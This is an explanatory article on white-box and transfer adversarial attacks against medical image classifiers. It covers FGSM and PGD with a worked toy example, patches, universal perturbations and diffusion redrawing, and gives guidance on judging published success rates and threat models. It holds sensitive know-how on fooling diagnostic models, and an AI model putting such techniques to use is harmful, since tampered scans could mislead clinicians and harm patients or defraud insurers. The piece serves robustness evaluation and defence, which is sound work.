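# White-Box and Transfer Attacks on Medical Imaging AI: Measuring and Reporting the Gap

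## White-box and transfer attacks on medical image classifiers

A medical image classifier is a model, now almost always a deep neural network, that takes an image such as a chest X-ray and returns the probability that the patient has a given disease. An attacker can often make it give a wrong answer by changing the pixels very slightly in a carefully chosen pattern, so that the image looks the same to a radiologist. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested such attacks on three diagnostic tasks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* and pointed to money as the motive. If an insurer paid for skin surgery only when an algorithm confirmed the need for it, a dishonest clinic would have a reason to tamper with the images it submits.

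Published success rates for attacks on medical image classifiers vary widely. Much of the variation is due to whether the researchers computed the attack on the target model itself (a white-box attack) or on a stand-in for it (a transfer attack).

### The classifiers and their tasks

The classifier's network computes a score from the pixels, and a final function converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. Software reports disease if that number is above a cut-off, often 0.5. A model that detects several findings returns one number for each.

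Most of the medical experiments use a few tasks with large public datasets. The first is detecting referable diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage from diabetes rated 2 or worse on a scale from 0 to 4. Graders rate the damage on a fundus photograph, a colour picture of the back of the eye. Finlayson and colleagues trained on a public collection of these photographs from the competition site Kaggle. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) also trained on this collection and counts 88,702 images in it.

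The chest X-rays in these studies come mostly from ChestX-Ray14, a set of 112,120 frontal images with labels for 14 findings, several of which can apply to the same patient. The studies don't always use the images for the same task. Finlayson and colleagues classified images only as showing a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) or nothing abnormal, while Bortsova and colleagues predicted all 14 findings and averaged the results.

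Melanoma models classify moles as malignant or benign from dermoscopy images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. The usual dataset in pathology is PatchCamelyon, which contains 327,680 small patches cut from scanned slides of lymph nodes. The model classifies each patch by whether its centre contains breast cancer that has spread.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, while its content stays the same to a human. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) write this as x̂ = x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the change. They require that the model's prediction for x̂ differ from the true label y and that the distance between x and x̂ be at most ε.

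Bortsova and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from edits that add a tumour to a healthy scan or remove one from a diseased scan, because those edits change the scan's content and make the classifier's new answer correct. This distinction is harder to apply to borderline cases. Finlayson and colleagues note that specialists often disagree about the true diagnosis, so an attacker who picks images they disagree on leaves a reviewer with little basis for judging the classifier's answer.

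In nearly all of this work, the perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel. It can't be interpreted without the intensity scale. Bortsova and colleagues settled on ε = 0.02 with intensities from −1 to 1, which is 1% of the full range, or about two and a half grey levels in an 8-bit image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same change would be ε = 0.01, so a reader who missed the difference would be off by a factor of two.

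### FGSM and PGD on two pixels

Most evaluations find δ with one of two methods, both of which use the gradient of a loss function L. The loss measures how badly the model's output disagrees with the correct label. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter.

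Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction in one step.

In a simplified example, an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each with a value from 0 to 1. Classifier A computes the score 4x₁ + x₂ − 2.4 and reports disease when the score is above zero. The image (0.6, 0.4) comes from a patient with the disease. Its score is 2.4 + 0.4 − 2.4 = 0.4, so A correctly reports disease. The logistic function converts this score to a probability of 0.60.

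Darkening either pixel lowers the score and so raises the loss. The loss gradient is about (−1.6, −0.4), and its sign is (−1, −1). With ε = 0.1, FGSM subtracts 0.1 from both pixels, giving (0.5, 0.3). The new score is 2.0 + 0.3 − 2.4 = −0.1, the probability drops to 0.48, and A classifies the patient as healthy.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

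xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to its edge. With α = 0.06, the first step on the toy image gives (0.54, 0.34) and a score of 0.1, which is not yet enough. A second step would give (0.48, 0.28), but that is 0.12 away from the original in each pixel, so the projection returns it to (0.5, 0.3).

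PGD and FGSM end at the same point because A is linear, so its gradient has the same sign everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for such a model. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image moves. PGD recomputes it at each step, while FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest possible change.

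A change of 0.1 would be easy to see in a real image. Real attacks can use much smaller changes because they alter far more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the attack moves the score by ε·m·n. A fundus photograph at the 512 × 512 resolution that Bortsova and colleagues used has 262,144 pixels. With an average weight size of only 0.001, a budget of ε = 0.01 could shift the score by about 2.6, enough to lower a probability of 0.9 to below 0.4.

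PGD has become the standard test of a model's worst case, and some evidence supports this use. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Their images were handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They also say that this does not rule out a better attack that gradient methods miss.

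### What the attacker holds

Computing the gradient in the formulas above requires the model's weights. A threat model, an explicit statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, must therefore specify which model's weights the attacker has. The target model is the one the attacker wants to fool. A surrogate model is one the attacker has and uses in place of the target. It may have been trained on the same images as the target (data parity) or on different ones (data disparity).

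| Attack | What the attacker uses | Other names in papers |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's own weights and gradients | |
| Transfer | A surrogate's weights and gradients, with no queries to the target | "black-box", "no-box" |
| Query | The target's answers to chosen inputs, without its weights | "black-box", "score-based", "decision-based" |

The last column causes confusion because sources define "black-box" differently. Bortsova and colleagues use it to mean a transfer attack by someone who cannot query the target. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, defines black-box evasion by the ability to query the model and lists transfer attacks separately. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use the term for both query-based and transfer attacks. From the word alone, a reader can conclude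 only that the attacker lacks the target's weights.

The label "black box" can understate what the attacker knew. For their "black box" attacks, Finlayson and colleagues trained a second model independently but with the same architecture as the target. NIST would call an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights "gray-box". Some attackers combine queries with transfer. They query the target, train a surrogate on its outputs, and then use adversarial examples made on the surrogate against the target. An evaluator should count this as a query attack, since it fails against a target that the attacker cannot query.

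The transfer gap is white-box success minus transfer success on the same target model, images and perturbation budget. In an early example from Mądry and colleagues, a hardened model for small colour photographs kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and 64% against transfer attacks.

### Why an attack loses strength on another model

Suppose a hospital runs classifier B, which computes the score 4x₁ − x₂ − 1.6. Its weight vector is A's rotated by 28 degrees, and both classifiers score the original image (0.6, 0.4) at 0.4. An attacker who has access only to A submits the image from the FGSM example, (0.5, 0.3). B scores it 2.0 − 0.3 − 1.6 = 0.1 and still reports disease. Darkening the first pixel lowered B's score by 0.4, but darkening the second raised it by 0.1.

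An attacker with B's weights would have darkened the first pixel and brightened the second, reaching (0.5, 0.5) and a score of −0.1. So at a budget of 0.1, the white-box attack on B succeeds and the transfer attack fails, even though the two classifiers agreed on the original image.

The transfer attack would succeed with a larger budget. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of images where its score is exactly zero. As the image moves in the direction the attacker computed on A, it crosses A's boundary at a change of 0.08 per pixel and B's boundary at 0.133. An attack with a budget between those figures fools only A, and one with a budget above 0.133 fools both.

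*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured these distances in real models. Goodfellow and others had already observed that different models may learn overlapping boundaries, which would help attacks transfer, but Tramèr and colleagues were the first to measure how close the boundaries lie. They trained logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks on handwritten digits and Android malware. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the test image. In one experiment with neural networks on digits, an image had to move an average of 1.64 (in straight-line distance, not per pixel) to cross the source model's boundary, and the source and target boundaries were 0.32 apart. The attack moved images by 5, which was enough to cross both boundaries. It would also have been enough against a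 target trained on adversarial examples, where the separation was 0.63.

Other measurements in the same study make transfer look less automatic than those results do. Tramèr and colleagues also counted the independent attack directions that two models share. With simple fully connected networks, they found about 44 directions per image that fooled the source model, and 25 of them also fooled the target. With convolutional networks, they found 15 that fooled the source, and 2 of them also fooled the target. The medical classifiers described above are convolutional, so the convolutional figures are the better guide, although the digit recognisers in the study are much smaller than those classifiers.

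Tramèr and colleagues also built a case where transfer fails altogether. A linear and a quadratic model both learned to tell 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in a pattern that predicted the digit perfectly but that only the quadratic model could use. Both models were still easy to fool, but attacks no longer transferred between them. Two accurate models can therefore have different weaknesses if they rely on different cues. The researchers left open whether any natural dataset behaves like this.

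Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the idea into a formula. Write g for the target's gradient on an image and ĝ for the surrogate's. If the perturbation is small enough to treat the loss as a straight line, and its total length is at most ε, a transfer attack raises the target's loss by

Δℓ = ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ ≤ ε · ‖g‖

The right-hand side is what a white-box attack achieves. Dividing the left-hand side by it gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. The transfer attack matches the white-box attack when the cosine is 1 and has no effect on the target's loss when it is 0. The size of g also matters, because a target with large gradients is easier to fool whatever surrogate the attacker uses.

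For the toy classifiers the cosine is 15/17, or 0.88, so an attack limited by total length would keep 88% of its effect. FGSM and PGD with a per-pixel budget kept only 60%, lowering B's score by 0.3 where the white-box attack lowered it by 0.5. The sign function gives every pixel the same weight, including pixels that hardly matter to either model, where the two are most likely to disagree. Demontis and colleagues note that the measure changes with the kind of budget, so an evaluator predicting the effect of a per-pixel attack should compute the version for that budget.

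Their experiments support the formula on small problems. They trained several kinds of target and surrogate models on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten 8s and 9s, and repeated this ten times. The ratio of transfer error to white-box error was higher when the gradients were better aligned, and the correlation was statistically significant. An evaluator who owns the target can compute the alignment without simulating any attacks, but real attackers cannot compute it because they do not have g.

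The attack itself partly causes poor alignment. The more steps an attacker takes on the surrogate, the more the perturbation can depend on that model's quirks. Wang and colleagues show this overfitting on 1,000 everyday photographs, using the network ResNet-50 as the surrogate. One-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images and a different network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. An iterative version of FGSM, close to PGD, raised the rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5%. Neither pair of rates gives a transfer gap, because the two rates in each pair belong to different targets.

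The inequality above does not always hold for real networks because their loss is not linear. A smooth surrogate sometimes leads to a better perturbation than the target's own jagged gradients do. Demontis and colleagues saw surrogate-based attacks beat white-box ones in some of their experiments on tampering with training data, and they cite a similar finding for altered test images. A negative transfer gap is therefore possible, but it is usually a sign that the white-box attack was badly tuned.

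Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that separately trained models have similar boundaries because networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. When a deep network and a softmax regression model (a linear-type model) both misread an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When a strongly non-linear model replaced the softmax regression, agreement fell to 54.3%. Linear behaviour therefore seems to explain a good part of transfer, but not all of it.

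### Reading an AUC below 0.5

Medical papers often report an attack's effect as a fall in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Suppose two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.6, and two healthy images score 0.7 and 0.2. The diseased image scores higher in three of the four diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

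When AUC is below 0.5, the model ranks diseased images under healthy ones more often than not, and at 0 the ranking is fully reversed. Ordinary image damage rarely lowers AUC this far, because it blurs the difference between the classes and pulls AUC towards 0.5. An attack can, because the attack formulas use the true label to lower the scores of diseased images and raise those of healthy ones. Bortsova and colleagues tested this difference with non-adversarial control noise of the same size, made by shuffling the perturbation's values among the pixels. Their models had an AUC of 0.86 on fundus photographs. A transferred FGSM attack reduced it to 0.44, and the shuffled version reduced it to 0.85.

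AUC can also hide a transfer gap. In the melanoma experiment of Finlayson and colleagues, white-box PGD reduced the AUC to 0.000 and the transfer attack reduced it to 0.071, a small difference. But accuracy was 0% under the white-box attack and 37.9% under transfer. The measures can differ this much because AUC depends only on how the model ranks diseased images against healthy ones, while accuracy depends on a cut-off. If an attack moves a diseased image's score from 0.95 to 0.60 and a healthy one's from 0.05 to 0.80, their order is reversed, but the model still classifies the diseased image correctly at a cut-off of 0.5.

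## Finding out what a published success rate measured

In the abstract of their 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues called their white-box and black-box attacks on medical classifiers "highly successful". Readers have to go to the results table to learn that the transfer attack left more than a third of the melanoma images correctly classified, and to the methods to learn that the surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

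### The attacker in the Finlayson experiment

Finlayson and colleagues trained one classifier each for retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma. Each was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network design. They started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and continued the training on medical images (fine-tuning). They split the images by patient, so no patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

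They then ran PGD for 20 steps with ε = 0.02. Their description of the attack doesn't give the intensity scale for this value. It also uses ε for both the step size and the budget, so anyone repeating the attack would have to look for both settings in the code.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that the attacker pastes over part of an image, so no per-pixel budget applies. They optimised each patch over the whole training set while varying its position, rotation and size, so the same patch can be used on any image. As a control, they pasted in "natural" patches made from the real images that the model had assigned to the target class with the highest probability.

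| Test images | Fundus: accuracy (AUC) | Chest X-ray: accuracy (AUC) | Dermoscopy: accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| Patch, transfer | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |
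| Natural patch | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |

The white-box PGD rows are identical for all three tasks, while the transfer rows are far apart. On fundus photographs, 0.01% is about one image, since the test set held roughly 12% of the 88,702 photographs. On dermoscopy images, the same network design, number of steps and ε left 37.9% correct. Had the researchers tested only fundus photographs, they would have found practically no transfer gap. (Turning these accuracies into success rates takes a correction for images that the target already misclassified before the attack.)

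The order of the tasks by damage also differs between the two attack methods. The transferred patch was much more damaging than transferred PGD on dermoscopy images and less damaging on fundus photographs, so a "black-box" result for one method can't substitute for a result for the other. The methods also suit different attackers, because PGD requires digital access to each image before it reaches the classifier, while a patch could be in place before the image is captured. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist fixing one to the camera lens, in which case a check for changes made after capture would find nothing wrong.

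The results with natural patches show that covering part of the image with convincing content does not by itself explain the adversarial patches' effect on accuracy. The evidence from the chest X-ray AUC is less clear, because a natural patch lowered it from 0.937 to 0.539 even though accuracy dropped by less than three points. A reader given only the AUC of 0.004 for the transferred patch would attribute the full drop to the adversarial pattern, although a natural patch also causes much of it.

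### Whether the surrogate saw the same images

Finlayson and colleagues do not state which images they trained the surrogate on. The README in their code repository, *adversarial medicine*, describes a single training script that reads from one training folder and one validation folder, and it offers downloads of "separately trained" weights for the black-box models. It mentions no second training set. Bortsova and colleagues list the experiment among earlier medical studies that assumed perfect data parity. So the surrogate very probably trained on the same images as the target and started from the same ImageNet weights.

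If so, the two models differed in little more than the random elements of training. Shared training data and shared pretraining both tend to help an attack transfer, so the 37.9% accuracy on dermoscopy images reflects an attacker who has both. An outsider could realistically get the same pretrained network. Finlayson and colleagues point out that medical developers mostly fine-tune one of a few ImageNet networks and often publish which one. An outsider is less likely to have a hospital's private training images.

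The README also reports that results with Inception, another standard network, were about the same. It gives no figures and doesn't make clear whether anyone tested attacks made on one architecture against the other, so the remark can't be used as evidence of transfer between architectures. Its author also warns of "big problems" in the datasets and trusts them only for proofs of concept.

### How many medical studies test transfer

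Dong and colleagues list medical attack studies from 2018 to 2024 in their survey and label each by attack scenario. They call transfer attacks "no-box" and query attacks "black-box". The totals below come from counting the rows of their table.

| Scenarios tested | Studies |
|---|---|
| White-box only | 33 |
| White-box and transfer | 13 |
| Transfer only | 4 |
| Query only | 6 |
| Gray-box only | 2 |
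| Total | 58 |

More than half of the studies therefore contain no evidence about an attacker without the target's weights. Seventeen tested transfer, but measuring the transfer gap also requires a white-box result, and only 13 studies (22%) have both. Some of those may have used different images or budgets for the two attacks. Dong and colleagues consider query and transfer attacks closer to clinical practice than white-box attacks, and call for more work on transfer.

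The labels in such a table still need checking. One of the six query studies lists FGSM, PGD and two related methods. These all need gradients, so the attacker must have had some model to compute them on, but the table does not identify it. The meaning of "gray-box" also varies. Unlike NIST, Dong and colleagues use the term for an attacker who trains an image generator with full access to the target's gradients and later produces adversarial examples without further access. The success rate of such an attack depends on the target's weights as much as a white-box rate does, although the attacker uses them only while training the generator.

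A study can also test transfer and still give the attacker more knowledge of the target than a black-box setting allows. According to Bortsova and colleagues, every black-box study of medical models before theirs trained the surrogate on the target's own data. The problem extends beyond medicine. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) reports that the popular way of evaluating transfer attacks makes an assumption that violates the black-box setting, and proposes an evaluation that gives the attacker no prior knowledge of the target.

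### A "black-box" attack that uses the target's gradients

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Attackers normally compute it from images like those the classifier was built for, but medical images are hard to get. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) used everyday photographs instead. They attacked three standard networks, Inception V3, ResNet50 and VGG16, which they had fine-tuned from ImageNet weights to classify skin lesions, cross-sectional retinal scans, and chest X-rays with or without pneumonia.

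The algorithm starts from a blank pattern and goes through 100,000 photographs in random order, using FGSM to adjust the pattern at each one while keeping its size below a fixed limit. For skin lesions and X-rays, the limit was 4% of the size of an average image, measured as straight-line length. A pattern computed from ImageNet photographs changed Inception's answer on about 80% of skin images and about 50% of chest X-rays. When the pattern was designed to produce a melanoma diagnosis, Inception labeled 97.1% of skin images as melanoma. A pattern computed from the real medical training images was equally effective, while the rate for a random pattern of the same size was 14.5%.

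Those FGSM steps use gradients from the medical classifier under attack. The abstract emphasises that the attacker needs no medical images but doesn't mention the weights. In the discussion, Minagi and colleagues write that, because the method needs no training data, its patterns "are regarded as black-box attacks", but they concede that these are not complete black-box attacks, since the algorithm needs the model's parameters. In the terms used here, this is a white-box attack by someone without medical data. The 97.1% figure shows that such an attacker loses nothing in this case by lacking patient images, but it doesn't measure what they would lose by lacking the model.

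Minagi and colleagues argue that an attacker could plausibly have access to a model's weights. Developers release some diagnostic models as open source, and hospitals may exchange models because they can't exchange patient data. Both are good examples of how an attacker could get white-box access. Minagi and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could estimate hidden weights, because so many medical models start from the same public ones. They did not test this last argument, which is the only one that would extend their figures to a target with private weights.

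Even with the target's gradients, the method sometimes failed. On VGG16, the ImageNet pattern produced a melanoma diagnosis for only 10.5% of skin images, barely more than the random pattern's 8.8%. Minagi and colleagues reported results for random patterns throughout, and these controls make some of the high success rates less impressive. When the chosen diagnosis was an ordinary mole, a random pattern produced it for 73.3% of images on VGG16, because the classifier already gives that diagnosis for most of the test set. The ImageNet pattern's rate was 86.6%, about 13 points higher.

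The 50% rate on chest X-rays needs a similar correction, but upward. Under the attack, the classifier labeled almost every X-ray normal. About half the test images were normal to begin with, so the pattern could change the answer only on the other half. The 50% rate therefore means that the classifier missed nearly all the pneumonia, which is a much worse clinical failure than missing half of it.

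### Three architectures without a transfer test

Newer attacks can be harder to trace because they no longer add a pattern to the pixels. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), Pal, Narayanan and colleagues attacked classifiers by redrawing the X-ray with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that follows a text prompt.

The attack first compresses an X-ray into the generator's internal representation and adds noise. The generator then removes the noise, guided by a prompt that describes a chest X-ray and uses a made-up word for the disease. The classifier scores the redrawn image. The attack passes the gradient of the classifier's loss back through the generator to the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and adjusts that encoder until the diagnosis changes. It selects the successful image with the smallest squared difference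 from the original, but sets no perturbation budget in the usual sense.

Pal and colleagues describe the classifier as "frozen", meaning that its weights stay fixed. The attack still computes gradients through the classifier, so the attack is white-box. On a task with one finding, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), it lowered the AUC from 0.793 to 0.389 for a DenseNet, from 0.756 to 0.565 for a ResNet and from 0.678 to 0.403 for an EfficientNet. On a task with 15 diseases, AUCs fell from between 0.781 and 0.832 to between 0.444 and 0.488.

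Pal and colleagues show that the white-box method works on three network architectures. Results "across architectures" are evidence of transfer only if the researchers made the images on one network and tested them on another. Pal and colleagues report no such test and leave transfer between independently trained models to future work, noting that it would be the more realistic black-box threat.

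They conclude that their attack does more damage than FGSM, PGD and a third established method. The comparison is hard to judge because they don't report the perturbation budget or number of steps for PGD. Their PGD lowered the ResNet's AUC on atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas white-box PGD lowered the AUC of all three of Finlayson's ResNet-50 models to 0.000. The tasks differ, but when a white-box attack barely lowers an undefended network's AUC, a weak attack is a more likely explanation than a robust network.

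It is also unclear which images the AUCs cover. Pal and colleagues write that they kept successful adversarial images for later evaluation, but the atelectasis AUCs can't come from those images alone. For this task, they count an attack as successful when the image's score ends up on the wrong side of 0.5. If the AUC were calculated only from such images, every diseased image would score below every healthy one and the AUC would be 0.

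An attack that redraws an image could also alter the disease it shows, so Pal and colleagues had a clinician read the images. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the multi-disease images, though the second figure appears only in the abstract. The reading changed for about one in four multi-disease images, so those images do not meet the definition of an adversarial example. Some of the fall in AUC on that task may reflect real changes in the images' content.

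These readings are a better check than the image-similarity scores that most studies rely on, but they are preliminary. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that they need several radiologists and a measure of how well those radiologists agree. They also don't report how often the clinician would change a reading when shown the same unaltered X-ray twice, so part of the 26.2% could be ordinary inconsistency.

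### A rate that hardly changes with the budget

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports both white-box and transfer results for seven attacks on seven models, at five budgets and on four medical datasets. Transfer success on convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% between the smallest budget and the largest, which was 16 times greater. Transfer success on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, was between 91.1% and 93.4%.

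One explanation for the flat curve is that the smallest budget was already large enough for most images. Another is that many of the "successes" have little to do with the attack, for example because the target model misclassified those images before they were perturbed. Success rates at budgets close to zero would distinguish between the two. If the rate stayed near 75% as the perturbation vanished, the attack would account for only a few percentage points of the reported success rate.

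The study may have a second limit, because its total of 3,500 configurations suggests that it tested transfer only within each model family. Four datasets, seven attacks and five budgets make 140 combinations, which leaves 25 pairs of surrogate and target. Seven models can form 49 such pairs if each attacks every model, including itself. Four models of one family and three of the other form 25 pairs if attacks stay within each family (16 + 9). If that explains the total, the transfer rates describe attackers who already know which type of network they face.

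*Beyond Attack Success Rate* also reports that an ensemble attack, which combines the gradients of several models, reduced the difference between white-box and transfer success to 1.1%. This is a small transfer gap only if the target model was not in the ensemble, because otherwise its gradients helped to build the attack.

### Questions to put to a reported rate

The answers are usually in the methods section or the code, and seldom in the abstract.

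1. Which model supplied the gradients? Find the loss that the attack increases and see which network's output it contains. If it is the target, the attack is white-box, whatever the paper calls it.
2. What did the surrogate share with the target? Ask separately about the architecture, the starting weights and the training images. "Independently trained" settles none of the three.
3. Did the target's answers influence the attack before the final test? Choosing the step size by trial on the target, or keeping only images that fooled it, takes queries that a pure transfer attacker can't make.
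4. Which images are in the denominator? It may be all test images, those the target first classified correctly, or those on which the attack succeeded against the surrogate.
5. What counts as success? A changed answer, a wrong answer and one particular wrong answer give different rates on the same images.
6. How large was the change, and on what scale? For a patch or a redrawn image, look for the measure that replaces ε.
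7. What was the rate with no attack, and with control noise of the same size?
8. Is there a white-box rate for the same target, images and budget? Without one, the paper contains no transfer gap, and subtracting a rate from another paper won't supply it.
9. Who checked that the content stayed the same? Look for the number of readers, the number of images and how consistently those readers judged unaltered ones.

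## Deciding what the attacker knows

Before running any attack, an evaluator has to decide how much the simulated attacker knows about the target model. The attacker may know only the diagnostic task, may have the model's weights, or may fall somewhere in between. This choice determines which model the evaluator computes the attack on.

### The ladder and who stands on it

| The attacker has | The evaluator computes the attack on | Who in medicine could be there |
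|---|---|---|
| The target's weights | The target itself | A vendor's employee; anyone, if the developer has released the model |
| Its architecture, pretraining and training data | A second model trained the same way on the same images | A research partner that supplied the images; anyone, if the design and the data are public |
| Its architecture only | The same architecture trained on other images | Hospital staff or outsiders who have read the vendor's publications |
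| The task only | A different architecture trained on other images | Hospital staff or intruders who know only what the product does |

Whether the attacker can query the target is a separate setting, because it doesn't depend on how much the attacker knows. A radiographer who knows nothing about the model's architecture may run images through the product every day, while a former developer who kept the training data may be unable to submit any. The evaluator should record query access alongside the rung, along with any limit on the number of queries.

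Anyone can have full knowledge of a model if its developer publishes it. Bortsova and colleagues put all their trained models online, so an attacker could compute white-box attacks on those research classifiers today. For products in use, the best figures come from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, 15.5% of them at healthcare companies. Of the respondents, 7.7% had made their model public and 75.5% gave outsiders no access to it. A white-box attacker also needs a way to submit altered inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both this and the model itself.

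Those percentages count only third parties, so they leave out some of the people most likely to have a medical model's weights. The questionnaire covered employees and clients separately, as access within a company. A vendor's engineers have the weights because they need them for their work. A hospital is a client, and it may have a copy if it runs the software on its own machines.

There is more evidence that insiders have access than that they would abuse it. Finlayson and colleagues describe hypothetical attackers, including an insurer that adds noise to retinal photographs showing mild disease so that it pays for fewer operations, and a drug company that tampers with the scans used to measure tumours in a trial. The nearest real case they cite is an ordinary fraud, in which a Florida dermatologist performed more than three thousand unnecessary procedures and was sentenced to 22 years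 in prison.

An attacker without the weights can approximate the model by repeating its training. This is easiest when the vendor fine-tuned a public network on public images and said so. The surrogate in the Finlayson experiment was very probably made this way, so the best-known "black-box" results in medical imaging describe an attacker whose knowledge is just one level below having the weights.

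*A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined the public documentation of 14 medical AI products. Seven vendors had published a summary of their method, and five had said where their training data came from, but neither item necessarily identifies the network or the dataset. All 14 had published what images the product takes and what it predicts, so any attacker could at least know the task for these products.

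Hospital and clinic staff have direct access to the images, but a vendor has little reason to tell them how the model works, so they usually have one of the two lower levels of attacker knowledge. Many can query the target model during their normal work. Even a clinic that never sees an insurer's algorithm learns something from whether the insurer pays each claim.

An outside attacker must first reach the images. Pal and colleagues list three ways to do this: manipulating the data before the model reads it, compromising the systems that process the images, and altering the images as they travel between systems. Much of this traffic goes through a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores a hospital's scans. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that over 90% of healthcare institutions have a PACS and that many of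 these systems lack modern security features. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, where anyone could view them without hacking tools.

An intruder who can view images on an exposed server could use them to train a surrogate, but may not be able to alter them before the classifier runs. AI assistance has also lowered the skill needed for a break-in. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), which covers a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an attacker who gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions and within 90 minutes had exploited a flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The agency itself emphasises speed and low cost. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven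 attacks*, it thinks the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

### The case for white-box testing

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that an evaluator should assume an attacker who knows everything about how the system works. One of their reasons is that random testing misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An attacker looks for failures on purpose. If a powerful attacker who knows the whole system can't make it fail, weaker attackers and random variation are unlikely to either.

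A model that resists every attack computed on a surrogate may still fail against an attack computed on its own weights. The result of a transfer test also depends on which surrogate the evaluator chose.

A poor choice of surrogate can make a model seem much less vulnerable to transfer attacks than it is. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine transfer attacks with 181 models that classify everyday photographs. Some of the models were "defended", meaning that their developers had trained or modified them to resist adversarial examples. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates. Against defended targets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the best attack with an undefended surrogate raised the average error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack with a defended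 surrogate raised it by 17.2 points. A developer who tested only with undefended surrogates would have underestimated the damage almost fourfold. White-box testing avoids this problem because it doesn't use a surrogate.

Carlini and colleagues' other main reason is that secrets leak. They appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from 1883 that a security system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues therefore allow a defender to keep something secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

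Keeping a medical classifier's weights secret is a weak defense, because an attacker may not need them and the vendor can't replace them quickly if they leak. An attacker who can query the model can train a copy on its outputs, and the copy may be close enough to the original for the attacker's purposes. To replace leaked weights, the vendor would have to retrain the model and update every installation, and hospital software changes slowly. Finlayson and colleagues point out that as recently as 2013, most hospitals coded diseases with a scheme published in 1978.

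Even replacing the leaked model quickly might not help much. If the vendor retrains the same network on the same images, the leaked model is an excellent surrogate for the new one. Finlayson's transfer attack on fundus photographs very probably used a surrogate trained this way, and it did almost as much damage as the white-box attack.

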